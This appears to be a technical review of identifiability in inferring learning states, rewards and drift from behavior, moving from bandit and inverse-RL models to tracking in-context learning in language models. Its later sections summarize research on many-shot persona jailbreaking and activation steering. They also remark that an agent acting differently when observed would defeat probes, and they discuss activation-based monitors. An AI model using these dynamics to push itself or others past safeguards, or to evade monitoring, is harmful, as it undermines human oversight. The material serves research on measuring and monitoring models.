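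| Rewards so far | α = 0.05, β = 4 | α = 0.2, β = 1 | Choices needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | No number is enough |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.59 | About 18,000 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.66 | About 340 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.71 | About 45 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.73 | About 9 |

The last column gives the number of choices needed for the difference to reach two standard errors, assuming that each choice comes from a fresh copy of the player with the same history. An observer who sees only the choice after a single reward can learn only that αβ is 0.2. The problem is weaker with two rewards and has almost disappeared with thirty, so identifiability depends on the experiment as well as on the model. The 2003 particle filter's trouble with very slow learners is a weak form of the same trade-off between α and β.

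In *On structural and practical identifiability*, Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction for models of cells, calling the exact problem structural and the weak one practical. They recommend a test called the *profile likelihood*. The observer fixes α at one value after another, finds the best β for each, and plots how poorly the model fits. If the curve is flat, α is exactly non-identifiable. If the curve has a clear lowest point but rises too slowly on one side to rule out any values of α there, the problem is weak. They show that a common shortcut, which calculates the uncertainty only from the curvature at the lowest point, can give a finite range when the true range has no limit.

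An observer who starts with a strong prior on α will end with a precise-looking estimate even if the record contains no information about α. Wieland and colleagues warn that informative priors mask non-identifiability in this way, and accept them only when they are based on real knowledge of the system.

### Exact symmetries of value

Softmax depends only on differences between values, so adding 10 to every Q leaves every choice probability the same. Learning doesn't reveal the shift either if the observer doesn't know what a reward is worth to the agent. When the rewards and starting values are both 10 higher, the delta rule keeps every Q exactly 10 higher.

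The scale of the values causes a more serious problem. van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, point out that a reward of 100 points need not mean the same to everyone. Let k be the weight that a player gives to rewards, so that the delta rule becomes

Q ← Q + α(kr − Q)

If the starting values are zero, doubling k doubles every Q, and halving β then restores the original choice probabilities. The learning rate α stays identifiable. Van Maanen and Miletić write that choices determine the ratio of β to k, but their learning rule implies that choices determine the product βk.

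Most studies set k to 1 for everybody, so a group that cares less about the reward will appear to choose more randomly. Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, remove both symmetries from a model that measures ability in interactive tasks such as peg solitaire. They subtract the average value in each state and divide all the values by one common scale. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* avoids the scale problem by multiplying the reward by β before the player learns from it, so the model has only one scale parameter. These conventions fix the units, but they can't show whether a player chooses carelessly or cares little about the reward.

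Behavior can distinguish a drop in β from a drop in k only for a short time after the drop. If β halves, the choices change at once. If k halves, they change gradually as the player learns new values for the machines. With α = 0.2, ten plays of a machine close 89 percent of the gap between its old value and its new one. Once the values of both machines have adjusted, a loss of interest in the reward and a loss of consistency predict the same choices in this task, so an observer who wants to know whether a goal has weakened needs to see the choices made during the transition.

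### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

The symmetries above assume that the agent tries to get what it values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy π perfectly and wants to find the pair (p, R) that produced it, where p(R) = π.

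Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π will do. Three extreme pairs fit any agent:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always outputs π.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
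- The agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever it does, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

We can't tell from choices alone whether a bandit player who nearly always chooses the better machine wants money and is good at getting it, or wants to lose money and is very bad at losing it.

A preference for simple explanations does not exclude such pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to produce π, so it can't be much simpler than π. The three extreme pairs add only a few instructions to π, which puts them among the simplest. A realistic account of a person's wants and biases takes a longer program. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the true pair also adds only a few instructions, so the reversed pair is about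 as simple as the true one. Program length depends on the programming language, and the argument holds for "reasonable" languages, a term that has no agreed definition. This leaves a gap in the proof, but the gap is of little practical help to an observer.

A similar reversal appears in preference-based learning, which infers rewards from people's comparisons of two outcomes. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) multiplies the difference in reward by a sensitivity for each rater, and proves that choices determine only the product of sensitivity and reward difference. Changing the sign of every reward and every sensitivity therefore leaves the comparisons unchanged.

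Watching the agent in more environments doesn't solve the problem, because the extreme planners can fit those policies too. The observer has to assume something about the planner or the reward that behavior can't confirm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for example, assumed that an agent searches a limited way ahead with some randomness. The observer may have good grounds for such an assumption, such as knowing how a developer built the agent, but those grounds have to come from outside the record of actions. For drift, the theorem means that an observer who sees the policy change can conclude that the planner or the reward changed, but can't tell which.

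### When different environments reveal the reward

If the observer does know the planner, the remaining ambiguity is much smaller. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that makes softmax choices based on long-run value, with a parameter λ that corresponds to 1/β. The observer knows λ, the policy π, the probabilities T of moving between states, and the discount factor γ, which sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward produces this policy and makes v the long-run value of each state:

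f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Since v is arbitrary, the observer has one free number per state.

Suppose an agent moves between rooms A and B, choosing at each step to stay or leave with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. The agent may have no preference, which corresponds to v = 0 in both rooms. But v could also be 0 in A and 10 in B. Apart from a constant common to all four actions, the formula gives a reward of 0 for staying in A, −9 for entering B, 1 for staying in B and 10 for leaving it. In A, the agent is indifferent because the −9 for entering B is offset by the discounted value of being there, 0.9 × 10. In B, it is indifferent because staying forever at 1 per step is worth 10, the same as leaving. The two reward functions represent very different preferences but produce the same random movement.

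Suppose that γ is 0.5 while the reward stays the same. An agent with no preference would still move at random. With λ = 1, an agent with the second reward would stay out of B 98 percent of the time and, if it started there, would leave immediately with the same probability. A few steps would be enough to distinguish the two agents.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result. Two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, determine the reward up to a constant if the two settings are *value-distinguishing*. This means that the equation

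w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for all states and actions only if w or w̃ is the same in every state. The tilde marks the quantities in the second setting. In words, no change in the values of states may affect both policies in the same way, apart from a constant.

The condition concerns exact policies, and settings that barely satisfy it leave the reward weakly identifiable. If the second discount factor in the two-room example is 0.89 instead of 0.5, the agent with the second reward chooses the better action only 52.5 percent of the time. An observer would need about 1,600 choices to distinguish that rate from 50 percent by two standard errors. Cao and colleagues make the same point about numerical stability. An observer who can choose the settings should therefore make them very different.

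A deadline can replace the second setting, since an agent with few steps left plans differently from one with many. Cao and colleagues prove that a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough to find the reward up to a constant in a world without chance events, if the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every state within d moves. The observer must know the policy at every step and what the final state is worth. The reward must also be the same at every step, so the result can't by itself support a claim that the reward has changed.

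All of these results depend on knowing how the agent plans, so they don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. They also apply to an agent that already plans optimally. For agents that are still learning, the 2026 theorems on learners' preferences showed that behavior can leave the reward undetermined even when the learner has no regret.

### Hidden states without names

HMMs have a harmless symmetry called *label swapping*. If an observer exchanges the names "engaged" and "disengaged" throughout the model, the probability of every record stays the same. A model with r states has r! equivalent versions, so a model with four states has 24.

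Label swapping causes errors when fitted models are compared. State 1 in a model fitted in January may correspond to state 3 in one fitted in June, so the observer has to match states by the behavior they produce. Averaging over labelings is also a mistake. If half of an observer's samples give states 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7 of playing B, and the other half reverse them, averaging makes the two states look identical, each with a 0.4 probability of playing B.

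Apart from the labels, behavior identifies most HMMs. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, prove this for *generic* parameters, meaning all except a set so thin that a random draw would land in it with probability zero. If the agent has r hidden states and κ possible outputs, the observer needs the exact probabilities of all sequences of 2k + 1 consecutive outputs, where k satisfies

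(k + κ − 1)! / (k! (κ − 1)!) ≥ r

For two possible outputs, this is 2r − 1, so four states require sequences of length seven. With three possible outputs, sequences of length five are enough.

Allman and colleagues don't describe the exceptional set themselves, but they cite an earlier theorem by Petrie that gives conditions under which identification is certain:

- The matrix of transition probabilities is invertible, and its eigenvalue 1 occurs only once.
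- Every output is possible in every state.
- In at least one state, all outputs have different probabilities.
- The model needs all of its states, so that no smaller one could do the same job.

Suppose an agent plays B with probability 0.1 in one state and 0.7 in the other, and its state is chosen at random with equal probability before each action. The transition matrix then has two identical rows, so it is not invertible. The agent's actions have exactly the same distribution as those of an agent with a single state that plays B with probability 0.4.

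The theorem covers parameters close to such an exception, but they are only weakly identifiable. If the agent keeps its state with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, successive actions have a correlation of only 0.0075. Detecting this correlation at two standard errors would take about 70,000 actions, and without it there is no evidence of more than one state.

The proof also assumes that the observer knows the number of states and that the process is *stationary*, meaning each state is as common early in the record as it is late. Learning often violates the second assumption. In the model of children sorting cards, going back to the old rule is practically impossible, so in a stationary version nearly every child would already have switched. For this kind of learning, an observer needs records of many learners from the beginning, and the theorem doesn't give the number required.

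### A changed agent or changed inputs

An agent with a fixed policy can behave differently when its inputs change. Suppose a language model refuses 2 percent of ordinary requests and 60 percent of risky ones. If the share of risky requests rises from 5 to 20 percent, its overall refusal rate rises from 4.9 to 13.6 percent with no change in the model. An observer who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model or the mix of requests has changed.

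This also affects estimated goals. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods that infer preferences from travel, notes that choices reveal payoffs only relative to the options and information that people have. If a model leaves out a factor that affects choices, that factor's effect becomes part of the inferred reward. A person who seems to like staying at home may have to look after children or have no way to travel. If a bus line closes, the model's estimate of the person's taste for staying at home may rise.

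Recording an agent's inputs can show whether a change in its behavior came from the agent or from the inputs, but only if the record includes every input that affects the behavior. If it doesn't, the observer can present exactly the same inputs at both times. For example, if the agent's refusal rate has risen overall but not on a fixed set of requests, the rise came from a change in the requests.

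### Learning or noise?

A player who learns fast from random payoffs keeps reacting to the latest outcome, which can look like random choice. Wilson and Collins show in simulations that the learning rate and the inverse temperature both affect how quickly a player improves and how erratic the player remains afterward. The recovery test in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* is an extreme case, because its estimates of high learning rates depended mostly on how noisy the actions were.

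The inverse temperature, β, is hard to estimate when it is very low or very high. In simulations for *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, the fitting procedure recovered learning rates and inverse temperatures well unless choices were close to random, since such choices contain little information about values. When β is high, the agent almost always chooses the better option. If two values differ by 0.6, an agent with β = 10 chooses the worse option about 2.5 times per 1,000 choices, and one with β = 20 does so about once per 160,000, so no session of ordinary length could distinguish β = 20 from β = 40.

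Language models can reach that upper end. When Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model to the bandit choices of three language models, the typical inverse temperature for machines with equal payoffs was effectively at the ceiling, between 4.998 and 4.999. It showed almost no variation, so its reliability as a measure of differences between runs was close to zero. The learning rate was highly reliable in the same fits. An observer who used this inverse temperature to look for drift would miss any change above the ceiling.

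Estimates also vary between sessions when the learner is constant. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, gave 69 people a bandit task twice, five weeks apart, and also simulated 100 learners whose settings were the same in both sessions. The table shows how the estimates from the two sessions correlated when the fit drew on information about the whole group:

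| Setting | Simulated constant learners | People |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Learning rate for gains | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Learning rate for losses | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The first column shows how much disagreement an observer should expect without any drift. Simulated learners that stayed constant reached only 0.56 for the learning rate for gains, so a new estimate of that rate is weak evidence of change. People were less consistent than the constant learners on all three settings, so the estimation noise in the simulations can't explain all of their disagreement. Their learning may really have changed over the five weeks, or the model may fit people less well than it fits agents simulated from it.

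### Learning that has not yet affected behavior

An agent may learn something that changes its policy only for inputs that have not yet come up. Every possible state then gives the observed action the same probability, so this probability cancels out of the update step and only the predict step changes the estimate.

In the earlier example, an agent switches from an old policy to a new one with probability 0.02 per step, and the observer starts with a probability of 0.05 for the new policy. If the two policies now act alike on everything the agent sees, the filter puts the probability of the new policy at 0.65 after 50 steps. With an assumed switching probability of 0.001, it would be 0.10. The observer has learned nothing about the policy from the agent's behavior, since both numbers follow from the assumed dynamics.

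*Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge* (Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues, 2019) describes what looks like hidden learning in mice trained to lick a tube for water after one tone and hold back after another. Between trials 1,500 and 2,000, the 14 mice licked after 96 percent of the correct tones and 81 percent of the wrong ones, so they seemed to have learned little. When the researchers removed the tube for a few trials, the mice still licked after 93 percent of the correct tones but after only 19 percent of the wrong ones. Seven mice followed throughout training reached expert level after about 1,765 trials when tested without the tube, compared with 4,728 in ordinary trials.

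The interpretation is disputed. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* (2022), Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues gave 60 people a similar task in which some blocks had no feedback. People again distinguished the stimuli better in these blocks, but they responded less to both kinds, by 8 percentage points for correct stimuli and 15 for wrong ones. In the model that best explained this, removing feedback weakened the general tendency to respond but did not change how closely choices followed learned values. The researchers suggest the same may be true of the animals. They had to fix the learning rate at 0.06 because learning rate and softmax temperature are strongly correlated in tasks without random payoffs, but other learning rates gave the same pattern of results.

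The mouse data don't fit this explanation very well. In a softmax model, a weaker tendency to respond lowers the log odds of licking equally for both tones. I would put no weight on a small difference calculated from average rates, but in the mice the log odds fell by about 0.6 for the correct tone and 2.9 for the wrong one.

When other mice pressed a lever instead of licking, the log odds fell by about 1.2 and 1.9, so a weaker tendency to respond could explain more of the effect in those mice.

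### Choosing what to probe

The table pairs each problem with the remedy most likely to help.

| Problem | Remedy | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate against inverse temperature | Longer runs of reward, response times | Little, given enough data |
| Value scale against inverse temperature | A fixed unit, close attention to transitions | Absolute strength of preference |
| Many rewards for one policy | Different discount rates, deadlines or environments | A constant |
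| Planner against reward | Knowledge of how the agent works | Whether that knowledge is right |
| Changed agent against changed inputs | Identical probes at both times | Changes the probes don't reach |
| Learning against noise | Repeated choices from the same state, recovery tests | Small changes |
| Learning not yet visible | Probes that call on what the agent may have learned | Anything nobody thought to probe |

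A good probe is a measurement for which the remaining explanations predict different results. In the method Wieland and colleagues describe, the observer collects all the parameter values that still fit the record, calculates what each predicts for every possible new measurement, and chooses the measurement with the widest spread of predictions. For the two bandit players, a choice after thirty rewards is a far better probe than a choice after two rewards.

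Probes can also change what they measure. Removing the tube signaled to the mice that no water was coming, and a probe that gives feedback can teach the agent something new. With a simulated agent or a language model, researchers can probe a saved copy and leave the original unchanged. If an agent behaves differently when it is observed, its answers to probes may not show how it behaves the rest of the time.

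### Response times as a second signal

*Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (Bera, Fengler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether response times help separate two kinds of learning. People had to learn which of three responses went with each of two to five pictures. They could hold recent answers in working memory, which is fast but limited, or slowly learn the value of each response from rewards. Both processes usually favor the same response, so choices alone can't show which one a person used. But reward learning should gradually shorten response times, especially when there are too many pictures to remember.

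For the recovery test, the researchers simulated data from two models, one of choices alone and one of choices and response times, then fitted each model to the data it had generated. The second model recovered the learning rate significantly better (p = 0.007), although it had more parameters to estimate.

They also checked the estimates against a later test in which people chose between pictures from different blocks, where working memory should be of little use. A calibration slope of 1 means that predicted probabilities are as extreme as they should be. The slope was 1.12 (consistent with 1) for the model with response times and 0.66 for the choice-only model, which had overestimated the learning rate and made predictions that were too extreme. The average prediction score over all test trials did not differ significantly between the two models, so including response times mostly improved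 the estimates and calibration.

Response times help only to the extent that the model of how people produce them is accurate. These models also have their own scale symmetry, as van Maanen and Miletić point out, so the researcher still has to fix one parameter to set the units.

### Testing recovery before trusting an estimate

The recovery tests described so far mostly check *parameter recovery*, which is whether a fit returns the simulated agents' true settings. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating settings across the range found in the real data. The researcher should also check whether the estimates correlate with one another when the true settings don't. Such a correlation shows that two parameters are trading off. If a better design or a different parameterization can't remove the trade-off, Wilson and Collins advise reporting it.

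Running the test on simulated sessions of several lengths helps identify the kind of problem. If the errors shrink as the sessions get longer, the parameters are weakly identifiable. If the errors level off while still large, the parameters may be exactly non-identifiable, or the fitting procedure may be faulty.

*Model recovery* applies the same test to whole models. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* simulated 200 participants from each candidate model, fitted every model to each simulated participant, and counted how often each model fit best. The resulting table, called a confusion matrix, has ones on the diagonal if recovery is perfect. *The value of confidence* also reports the reverse probability, that a model produced the data given that it fits best, which is what an observer of a real agent needs.

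The probability that model comparison selects a drift model when an agent drifts can differ greatly from the probability that an agent drifts when the comparison selects that model. Suppose the comparison selects the drift model for 60 percent of simulated agents that drift and 5 percent of those that don't. If half of all agents drift, an agent for which it selects the drift model has a 92 percent chance of drifting. If only one agent in ten drifts, the chance is 57 percent.

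Recovery tests can miss errors that arise when an agent doesn't fit any model on the researcher's list, because the simulated agents all come from those models. For example, a filter that leaves out forgetting can pass every test on agents that never forget, yet wrongly estimate a change in learning rate when an agent does forget. Adding simulated agents that break the model's assumptions makes the test more informative, but only about the violations that somebody has thought of.

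### Predicting without knowing the state

An observer can still make any prediction that is the same for all the compatible states. If two players differ only in the scale of their values and in β, every prediction about their choices in that task is the same, so the observer doesn't need to tell the players apart to make it. Wieland and colleagues note that some models predict well even though their parameters are not identifiable.

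Predictions become unreliable when conditions change in a way that makes the compatible states produce different behavior. In the two-room example, both rewards predict random movement while conditions stay the same. If the penalty for entering room B were removed, the agent with no preference would keep moving randomly, while the other would enter far more often. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction in economics. A model of behavior alone can predict the effect of a new policy if similar policies have varied enough in the past. Denmark's tax on new cars had long been among the highest in the world and had varied little, so economists who wanted to predict the effect of a cut had to estimate car owners' preferences.

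It is therefore safer to report all the compatible states than only the best one. For each prediction, the observer can search all the parameter values that fit the record acceptably and report the lowest and highest results. An observer who can't distinguish the two bandit players should predict a probability of 0.55 for the choice after one reward, and a range that includes at least 0.71 to 0.83 for the choice after ten.

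## Tracking in-context learning in language models

An observer can sometimes measure a language model's learning state, rather than only infer it as with a mouse or a person. As long as the weights stay fixed, the same context gives the same probabilities for the next output, apart from small numerical differences. In state-space terms, the context is the state, so an observer who has the whole context can see the state directly.

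### When a filter still helps

An observer with a copy of the model and the whole context can find out how the model would respond to any question by adding the question to a copy of the context and reading the probabilities of the possible answers.

Many observers lack some of what they would need for this and have to infer the missing part from behavior. A company that pays for access to a closed model can't copy its weights, and the provider may hide the output probabilities, the model's reasoning or part of its instructions. Someone who watches an agent trade stocks may see the trades but not the emails the agent read before making them.

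A filter can also help an observer who has access to everything but wants a compact summary. A context of 100,000 words determines how the model will behave, but an observer who reads it may still not know whether the model's behavior is about to change. To predict that, the observer needs a few numbers that summarize the context and a rule for how those numbers change.

### The belief-dynamics model

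Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) proposed such a rule in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first posted in November 2025. They filled a model's context with answers from a persona it normally avoids, such as someone with psychopathic traits. Each example asked whether the model would say a given statement and gave the persona's yes-or-no answer. Llama-3.1-8B still answers new questions much as before after a few examples, but it answers like the persona after enough of them. The attack known as many-shot jailbreaking exploits the same effect.

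The rule treats the model as a Bayesian learner that is deciding between two explanations, the persona and its usual behavior. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of the persona are their starting value plus the evidence from the examples. If every example added the same amount, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples N. Earlier studies had found that language models improve more slowly than that as the context grows, so the rule discounts the evidence:

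log odds = b + γN^(1−a)

Here b is the starting value, γ is the strength of the evidence and a is the discount. A logistic function turns the log odds into the probability of answering like the persona. With b = −6, that probability starts at 0.2 percent. With γ = 0.5, it then rises as follows:

| Probability of the persona's answer | Examples needed if a = 0 | Examples needed if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
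| 10% | 8 | 58 |
| 50% | 12 | 144 |
| 90% | 16 | 269 |

The second intervention in the paper is *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its outputs toward a concept. Steering with strength m adds km to the log odds in the formula, where k is a constant, so it works like a change in b. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the tipping point falls from 12 examples to 8, or from 144 to 64.

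Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas with up to 128 examples and a range of steering strengths. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model, averaged them over many contexts, and fitted the four constants. On steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. Predicted and actual tipping points had a correlation of 0.97. The formula also worked for a task in which the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

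The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence of a close match than it seems, because any two curves that rise from near zero to near one correlate strongly. Suppose one curve reaches its tipping point, a probability of 50 percent, at 12 examples, and another with the same slope reaches it at 14. Compared at every fourth example from 0 to 24, the curves correlate at 0.98, even though the second curve's probability at 12 examples is only 27 percent. The result for the tipping points is more informative.

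Both results concern new steering strengths, and the data for the fit already covered the full range of context lengths. An observer who wants a warning must predict a tipping point before the conversation reaches it, which is harder. A curve with b = −6, γ = 1 and a = 0.5 matches the a = 0 curve in the table at zero and four examples (0.2 and 1.8 percent), but it tips at 36 examples instead of 12. The curves clearly differ by ten examples, when the a = 0.5 curve is at 6 percent and the a = 0 curve is at 27 percent, but by then the a = 0 curve has almost tipped.

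A single conversation may also not follow the curve, since Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than raw data. And every example in their contexts supported the persona, while a real conversation usually contains evidence for and against it.

### Belief or copying?

An S-shaped curve doesn't show that a model infers which persona the examples come from. Language models can also copy from earlier text using *induction heads*, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Repeating the most common answer can't explain the persona results, because half of the statements call for a yes and half for a no, but copying the answers to similar earlier statements might explain part of them.

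The two accounts predict different behavior on new questions. A model that has inferred a persona should apply it to topics that never came up in the examples, while a model that copies would need a similar example.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, looked for evidence of each in a simpler task. The prompt is a random walk among 16 words, some of which are neighbors, and the model has to name a neighbor of the current word. In one version the words form a ring with 16 connections, and in another they form a four-by-four grid with 24. They mixed walks from the two in different proportions and fitted a belief-dynamics curve to the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on each. They let b depend on the number of bits needed to describe the graph, which is 64 for the ring and 96 for the grid.

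The model needed more evidence for the grid than for the ring. A learner that prefers simple explanations would behave this way, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that induction heads would treat both graphs alike. But a copying mechanism that grows stronger with repetition would also learn the ring first, because each move on the ring is repeated more often. Counting both directions, the ring has 32 possible moves and the grid has 48, so in a walk of 200 steps each move appears about six times on the ring and four times on the grid.

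The researchers then took two prompts that ended in the same word, one from each graph, and inserted the first prompt's activations at that word into the second. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for the first graph. That result is expected under either account, because late activations at the last word largely determine the next word. The transfer also worked for connections that had never appeared in the second prompt, but those connections could have appeared in the first prompt, which supplied the inserted activations.

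Stronger evidence that the model infers a structure comes from steering. Kowalyshyn and colleagues computed one general direction for "grid rather than ring" and added it to the activations for new ring prompts. This recovered 45 percent of the difference between the two graphs, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. Another measure did not support structural inference. If the model had internalized the ring, the activations for neighboring words should have moved closer together as the context grew, but the normalized distance went from 0.785 to 0.828, with an uncertainty of 0.076. They conclude that copying and structural inference work side by side, which is plausible, but their tests don't show how much each contributes.

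### Beliefs that change with every sentence

The belief-dynamics formula applies to two options and evidence that always points the same way. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied a less orderly case by following Llama-3.1-8B through short stories. To track six emotions, they added questions to copies of the text after each sentence, such as how sad the story was on a scale from 0 to 10. They then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole, sadness rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped further down, and both reverse when he rescues them.

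The researchers describe such a record as a trajectory through a *conceptual belief space*, in which related concepts lie close together. They computed the distances between the six emotions from the ratings and again from the activations, and the two sets correlated at 0.92.

They also trained *linear probes*, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. The probes used only activations from the story, before any question, and predicted the ratings in new stories with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.11 for a set of arbitrary concepts, so a probe can work nearly as well when the concepts have no clear relation.

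An observer could run such a probe after every sentence, which makes it close to a live tracker. It has no transition model, though, so it can't distinguish a real change from an error in one reading. A filter could combine successive readings, but it would need an assumption about how fast the ratings change, and in fiction a single sentence can reverse the mood.

The direction a probe finds may also differ from the one the model relies on. The researchers had to steer seven layers at once because later layers canceled the effect of steering along a probe's direction in a single layer. Steering toward sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, which an observer who tracked only one emotion would miss.

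### Reward-learning models and their successors

An earlier approach treated language models like participants in a psychology experiment. In 2024, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* fitted delta-rule models to the choices of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral in five bandit tasks. With a neutral prompt, the average learning rate was 0.48 for outcomes that confirmed expectations and 0.17 for outcomes that contradicted them, much like the confirmation bias reported in people. The value the language models gave a payoff also depended partly on how it compared with the other option's payoff, so they sometimes overvalued an option that had only appeared next to a worse one.

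Each of these offline fits pools 30 runs, so it can't show a change within a run. The researchers also set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a language model give its most probable answer almost every time. The fitted inverse temperature, about 20 during learning and 11 in a later test, therefore measures how closely the delta rule matched the models' choices, not how random those choices were.

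*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt the delta rule as a transition model. Language models sorted questions into as many as 150 categories and were told only whether each answer was right. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6 to 72 percent on one dataset when the prompt contained a random selection of its past correct answers. When the prompt listed every past answer with its outcome, the models did not learn effectively. Accuracy also sometimes dropped suddenly and then recovered. A delta-rule learner learns from failures as well as successes, and its values change gradually when the learning rate is low, so a filter based on that rule would probably infer the wrong learning state from both patterns.

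A more recent model describes the agent as weighing evidence rather than learning values. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), Guiomar, Torre and colleagues gave people and language models four buttons. One button shows red 90 percent of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player tests buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one.

For every round u, the researchers calculate how much the new evidence should change the log probability of each button. Their model weights this evidence according to the player's memory. After t rounds, the model multiplies the evidence from round u by exp(−d(t − u)) for a forgetful player, so older evidence counts less. For a stubborn player, it multiplies the evidence by exp(−d(u − 1)), so the first rounds count most. With d = 0.2, evidence from five rounds ago keeps 37 percent of its weight for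 the forgetful player, while the sixth round gets 37 percent of the weight of the first for the stubborn player. A softmax rule turns the weighted total into a choice, with separate settings for how strictly the tests and the final answer follow the evidence.

For all 38 players, the fitted model predicted new choices better than the player's overall choice frequencies did. This is a weak baseline, but the researchers could also recover the model's settings in simulations. When language models reasoned at length, their memory weighted all rounds more equally, and their final answers followed the evidence more strictly. Extended reasoning reduced losses from poor use of the evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but reduced losses from poor choices of what to test by only 3.0.

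As in the face-and-house experiment, the observer uses the choices only to estimate the settings. Here the settings stay constant across all of a player's games, so the model can't detect a change in how a player weighs evidence.

### Temporal-difference signals in activations

Fitting a language model's choices well doesn't show that the model computes anything like the fitted values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for such values inside Llama 3 70B. The model played a game in which it first chose left or right, which led to one of two places, and then made a second choice there that brought a reward. It did better than chance, while the 8-billion-parameter version did not.

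The researchers compared the model's choices with Q-learning, which extends the delta rule to sequences of choices. After action a in state s leads to state s′, the rule is

δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Here γ is the discount on later rewards. The *temporal-difference error* δ includes the value of the best option in the next state, so the first choice can gain value even though it leads to no immediate reward. Q-learning fit the choices better than a version without future rewards, with a negative log likelihood of 2,729 compared with 2,864 (lower is better).

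To find the error inside the model, the researchers trained *sparse autoencoders* on each of the 80 layers. These networks rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of features, few of which are active at once. The researchers then compared the features with the δ of the fitted Q-learner. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58, which corresponds to about a third of the variation in δ. Chance may have raised this correlation somewhat, since it was the highest among many features.

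The interventions are better evidence. Setting this one feature to zero made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner. Removing the least correlated feature in the same layer did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. A stricter control would have removed a feature that was equally active but tracked something else.

In a second task, Llama observed Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid. It read their moves and rewards and predicted their next moves, and its predictions were better with the true rewards in the prompt than with random ones. Several of Llama's features correlated with the agents' temporal-difference errors at 0.75 or more. Removing four of these features clearly reduced the accuracy of the predictions, while removing four control features hardly reduced it. Some of the correlation may come from the rewards alone, because errors calculated without any future rewards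 also correlated strongly with Llama's features.

### Checking a fitted state against activations

Guiomar and colleagues used their behavioral model to predict how activations would change over a game, and tested the predictions in the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. In one example game, the evidence favored button C until about round 11 and then button A. The fitted memory followed this switch when the language model reasoned at length, but continued to favor C when it reasoned briefly.

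The researchers averaged the activations for each chosen button, then compared each round's activations with these averages to find the closest one. With long reasoning, the activations moved away from C's average in round 12 and were closest to A's from round 14 on. With short reasoning, they stayed near C's average throughout.

This matches the prediction, but the result comes from only one game, and the activations may not show more than the choices do. They came from the last five words or word parts of the model's reasoning, by which point the model may already have written its choice. The averages are also defined by choice, so activations close to A's average may only mean that the model is about to pick A. A stronger test would compare rounds where the model makes the same choice but the fitted memory differs.

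Developers have a practical reason to read activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that more of a capable model's thinking may happen outside its written reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, though its interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense.

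### Goal drift within a context

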